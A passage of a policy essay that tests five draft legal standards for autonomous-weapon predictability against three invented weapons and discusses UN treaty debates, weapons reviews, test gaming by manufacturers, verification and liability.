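The differences show up when all five sentences apply to the same invented weapons.

The sea gun shoots down incoming missiles. A small network with fixed weights aims it using radar readings. The navy has put a floating barrier around nine square kilometres of water and keeps ships and aircraft out. Engineers have proved that no round can land outside the barrier, and the gun has completed 10,000 simulated engagements without a failure.

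The vision drone hunts tanks around a town for up to an hour. A large neural network flies it directly from camera images. The drone hit a civilian lorry twice in a million simulated runs. A verifier could not establish whether the drone would always stay inside its marked area.

The learning turret shoots down small drones over an airfield, and its network adjusts its own weights after every engagement. A separate monitor, which never changes, makes the turret hold fire unless the barrel points into a marked arc of sky. Engineers have proved that the turret can't fire outside the arc. Before delivery, the turret completed 5,000 simulated engagements without a failure.

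| Draft | Sea gun | Vision drone | Learning turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Probably passes | Reviewers could disagree | Probably fails |
| Rate limit | Passes | Passes, if the simulator resembles the battlefield | Fails after its first update |
| Proof duty | Passes | Fails, because the verifier was undecided | Passes |
| Safety case | Passes | Depends on the reviewer | Probably fails while it keeps learning |
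| Use limits | Passes | Fails, because civilians are present | Fails, because its software changes |

The sea gun does well by every measure, but a strict assessor might still reject it under the standard. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and the gun's network was trained, even though its weights are now fixed. Much of the gun's success also depends on the barrier. In a busy strait, the proof would still hold and every round would still land inside the same nine square kilometres, but that area would contain ferries. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a talk at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, makes a similar observation about existing close-in defence guns, saying that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours.

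The vision drone passes the rate limit but fails the proof duty, and the learning turret does the reverse, because the rate limit concerns what a weapon hits and the proof duty concerns where it can shoot. Only the sea gun would pass if the law required both kinds of evidence. All three weapons would pass if the law accepted either kind, even though the turret might have learned the day before to fire at rescue helicopters inside its arc.

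The vision drone failed twice in a million simulated runs, which supports an upper bound of about 6.3 failures in a million. The real failure rate could be nearly 160 times that bound before it exceeded one in 1,000, so even a tenfold rise like the M85's would leave it well below that level. But if an enemy finds a decoy that fools the drone one time in ten, and uses it against one flight in 100, the decoy alone produces one wrong strike in 1,000 flights. That uses up the whole margin, and the risk did not show up in the simulated runs.

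Under the rate limit, the learning turret's test count restarts at zero with every update. Its maker could save up the changes, test each new version overnight and install it only after 3,000 clean simulated runs. That would turn the turret into a series of fixed weapons, which is an improvement. But a version whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker produced one such version every night for a year, about 18 would pass.

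The hold-fire monitor doesn't relieve the turret's commander of other duties either. The ICRC holds that a technical feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, is not enough by itself to meet the obligation to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The commander would still have to find out whether rescue helicopters use the arc.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, so if a predictability test were simply added to it, one government could order the vision drone, choose the forbidden set and the test distribution, and judge the result.

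Whether a state has signed the protocol is a poor guide to how well it reviews its weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the September meeting that some states outside the protocol have developed effective review procedures, while some states inside it have none.

The delegates also argued over wording that would determine how demanding the tests are. Utrecht University's representative objected to dropping the word "variable" from a passage on test environments, because a state could then test in only a few convenient settings, and proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Ireland's delegate doubted that simulations alone would be enough, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary". The vision drone's file contains a million simulated runs and no other runs, so a reviewer who agreed with Ireland would require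 field trials.

A better arrangement would split the choices among people with different interests. The treaty would contain a minimum forbidden set, which might cover medical vehicles, buses and anything outside the marked area. States could add to it but not remove anything. Commanders would state the operating domain, since they know where they intend to fight. They would have a reason to describe it honestly, because too narrow a description would make the weapon unlawful in the places where they need it. A laboratory that neither built nor ordered the weapon would draw the test scenarios.

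A state can still avoid any test by defining terms so that the test doesn't cover its weapons. Lundgren and Wood write that British military doctrine once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". The defence ministry could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim, and the ministry has since softened it. An army that wanted to keep the learning turret could try to avoid a predictability test in a similar way, by calling the turret's nightly changes "calibration".

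The draft text at the September talks required a new review of a modified weapon when the change had a "substantial impact" on how it selects and engages targets. New Zealand's delegate pointed out, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, that a state may have to carry out the review to learn whether the impact is substantial. The American alternative would cover changes that could make a weapon's use unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially alter the circumstances in which it is lawful. It has the same flaw for a neural network, because nobody can tell from a list of altered weights which circumstances have changed. A quick, fixed test could avoid this circularity. The army would run every new version through the same few thousand scenarios and order a full review if the new version chose different targets from the approved one in more than a handful.

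### Tuning a weapon to pass

A maker who knows the test scenarios can train the weapon on them. If the vision drone's developers obtained a copy of an official test with 3,000 street scenes, they could train the drone until it got every scene right, even if it still failed in one new scene out of 50. The test would then support a failure rate of one in 1,000 when the true rate is twenty times higher.

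The usual remedy is to publish the ranges that testers draw from, such as the height of the sun and the types of vehicle, but keep the scenarios secret and draw new ones for each test. Makers would then know what conditions the weapon must handle, but could not train it to pass those particular scenarios.

Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. A weapon whose failure rate sits exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test. If its maker may submit slightly different versions as often as it likes, the chance that at least one passes is

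1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k attempts, which exceeds half by the fourteenth. The laboratory can correct for this by counting every attempt and demanding more each time. For fourteen attempts to carry a combined 5% risk of a lucky pass, each would need about 5,600 clean runs instead of 3,000. This works only if the laboratory learns of all the attempts, including those the maker conducted privately with a similar simulator.

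Makers and operators can also get around the other drafts. Under the use limits, an operator could press the activation button again after twelve hours and leave a weapon running for months, so the law would need to require the operator to reassess the area before each activation. Under the proof duty, a maker could ask for approval of very loose limits, which would be easy to prove but would protect nobody. One advantage of the safety case is that it has no fixed target, but a maker can still learn what a particular reviewer likes to read.

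### Checking an enemy's weapon

Military secrecy defeats most of these remedies once the state doing the checking is a possible enemy. An opponent who saw the vision drone's test file would learn which objects the drone confuses with tanks and in what light. An opponent who had the weights could search for decoys on its own computers. *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, May 2026) identifies the same obstacle.

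According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate insisted in a closing statement that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. The United Arab Emirates supported exchanging practices on legal reviews only if the exchange remained voluntary and protected national security and intellectual property.

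As a partial solution, a state could commit to one version of the vision drone's software without revealing it. A standard program can reduce the software to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single weight and can't be used to reconstruct the software. The state would deposit the fingerprint with a neutral body before using the weapon. If investigators later recovered a drone with readable software, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, they could compute the software's fingerprint and check whether it matched the version the state had reviewed. They still wouldn't know whether the review had been honest, and a state could prevent even this check by encrypting the software.

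Records would also help enforce a predictability test. Utrecht University's representative proposed that states keep logs sufficient to recount and review how a weapon functioned. An attack drone that explodes on impact destroys its own memory along with the target, so the useful log is the one the army makes before launch, listing the software version, the marked area, the permitted targets and the time. The army could also lodge a digital fingerprint of that log and disclose the log itself only after an incident.

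The use limits are the easiest of the five drafts to check from outside. An investigator can record a burnt-out lorry's location, its cargo and the time of the strike without access to the drone's network. The investigator would need the sealed file to detect a breach of the area limit, but even without the file, a cargo of furniture is evidence that the weapon struck something that wasn't military by nature.

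None of the existing talks is likely to produce inspections soon. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to prepare an instrument. Any state that feared inspection could block it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia objected even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the group's mandate. For now, a predictability test would have to work mainly through national reviews, buyers who can demand evidence from foreign makers, and allies who share equipment.

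### Rival experts in court

Most of these disputes would reach a court only after someone had died. Suppose the vision drone hits a lorry carrying a family out of the town. The family's expert simulates 300 streets like the one where it happened, and the drone fails in six of them, or 2%. The maker's expert answers that the drone failed only twice in a million runs. Both experts can be right, because if such streets made up only 100 of the million runs, a 2% failure rate on them would produce about two failures.

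Under the standard, the judges would have to decide which of these figures describes "the circumstances of use", probably with little training in statistics. Under the rate limit, they would only have to decide whether the street lay inside the drone's stated operating domain. If it did, the approval was flawed because the test had barely sampled a place where the army was allowed to fight. If it didn't, the operator launched the drone where she had no permission to use it. Either way, the court can examine the conduct of a particular person or office.

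The family's expert also has the benefit of hindsight, knowing which lorry was hit and being able to search for the lighting and angle that reproduce the mistake. Reproducing it shows that the weapon had a fault, but not that the operator should have known about it. The ICRC says that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. A court should therefore ask separately what a diligent search would have found before launch and what information the operator had.

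Once a small checking program has confirmed a proof, experts can dispute only whether the proof's model matches the real weapon. They can investigate that by measurement.

### Who carries the burden when the verifier can't decide?

An "undecided" verdict doesn't show whether the vision drone is safe, so someone has to bear the consequences of not knowing.

Before launch, the burden of proof should fall on the state that wants to use the drone, because it holds the weights and the simulator and can change the design. The army could fit a fixed monitor that turns the drone back before it reaches the edge of its area, and prove the monitor's behaviour instead of the network's. If the burden fell on objectors, they would have to find a failure in software they are not allowed to see.

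If a drone's predictability is still undecided after a strike, the legal consequence depends on the kind of case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and an undecided verdict on predictability can't do that. In a claim for compensation against the state, the law could presume that the drone was unfit if the army can't produce the evidence it relied on to approve it. An army that had done the tests and kept the records would not face this presumption, even if the tests hadn't proved the drone predictable.

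### Soldiers and drivers are unpredictable too

Critics of a predictability test can fairly object that the law has never required people to pass one. Nobody has proved that a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier will hold fire, and drivers don't have to show that their crash rate will stay below a set limit before getting a licence. If human crews hit the wrong vehicle on one mission in 50, banning a drone that does so on one in 500 would lead to more civilian deaths.

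The last point is a strong argument against setting the limit without looking at human performance, and against the proof duty, under which a machine can fail even though it does better than any crew. It is a weaker argument against testing as such, because the law manages unpredictable people with training, supervision and punishment, none of which works in the same way on a network. Copies of a network are also identical, unlike people. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misidentifying a new type of ambulance, independently of one another, about ten will get it wrong. If one network has a 1% chance of having the same blind spot and is installed in 1,000 drones, either none of them gets it wrong or all of them do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but only the drones can attack every ambulance at the front before anyone notices. A bad update could likewise cause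 the same mistake across a whole fleet of robotaxis.

### Predictable weapons can do terrible things

Conroy argued in the 2024 talk that a focus on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. What counts as predictable enough will probably depend on the decision-maker and on military objectives. Conroy said that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms that AI has enabled in current wars, with humans in the loop and limited AI that did exactly what they asked.

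A predictability test would not prevent deliberate attacks on civilians. A commander who decides to destroy a market can do it with the best-tested missile in the arsenal, and better prediction only makes the attack more efficient. But that attack is already a crime. A predictability test is meant for operators who want to obey the law but can't tell what the weapon will hit. Both problems can exist in the same war, and solving one doesn't remove the need to address the other.

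Conroy's objection is stronger as a warning about priorities. Diplomats spent days debating the adverb before "predictable" when they could have discussed how commanders choose targets. An army might also use a certificate as an excuse, answering every complaint about civilian deaths by pointing out that the weapon had passed its test. In the talk, Conroy still recommended test measures and scenarios that include the factors relevant to IHL, and rated stronger legal reviews as the easiest improvement to achieve.

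### Too precise or too vague?

A precise limit gives makers no reason to improve a weapon that already meets it. If the rate limit is one in 1,000, the vision drone's maker has no reason under the limit to reach one in 100,000, even if doing so would take only a little more money. A vague standard leaves too much room for interpretation. A state that judges its own weapon in secret will tend to interpret "adequately predictable" to include what it has already bought.

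Drafters can reduce the first problem by treating the number as a minimum. The ICRC wants any new limits to supplement existing IHL, so a commander whose drone met the minimum would still have to take every feasible precaution, including choosing a safer weapon if one is available. The second problem is harder to fix within the standard itself. Published examples help assessors agree, as they did for the employees who sorted systems under the EU's AI Act, but states seldom publish their weapons reviews.

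### Is existing law enough?

JURIST reports that at the November conference Russia contended that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms over new treaty prohibitions. The case for existing law is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. That law already bans indiscriminate weapons, and the ICRC itself says that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it recommends.

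In September, Russia's delegate objected to a draft ban on manufacturing autonomous weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate called the ban "nonsense", arguing that legal reviews must already stop such weapons before anyone produces them.

That argument assumes that every state conducts reviews and that the reviews work. Ukraine's delegate had good reason to doubt that every state conducts them. The ICRC points out that states also disagree about which limits existing law contains, so two honest reviewers could examine the vision drone and reach opposite conclusions. Existing law may well be enough for a state that tests thoroughly and refuses to use weapons it doesn't understand, and a written test would add little work for that state. The test would matter for states that don't take these precautions, but they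 are also the least likely to accept it.

### Could the law leave predictability out?

Applying the use limits produced definite verdicts on all three weapons without requiring any predictions. This suggests going further than any of the delegates' amendments by dropping the word "predictability" and regulating area, duration, targets and learning directly.

Landmines are a mixed precedent for limits on use. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the limits in 1996. The ICRC recounts that states found even the tighter limits insufficient for anti-personnel mines, which most of them then banned. A drone that flies for an hour is easier to confine than a mine that lies in a field for decades, but experience with mines shows that limits on use can fail when armies don't keep to them.

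Direct limits also work only if the weapon stays within them. A marked area protects the next village only if the drone stays inside it, and somebody has to establish that with a monitor or a proof. A limit on targets depends even more on evidence about the network. The ICRC compares two weapons. One is set to recognise a type of military submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other is set to recognise utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Testing would reveal little about the first weapon that the submarine's signature doesn't already settle, but for the second it is crucial to know how often the weapon strikes similar trucks full of people trying to get away.
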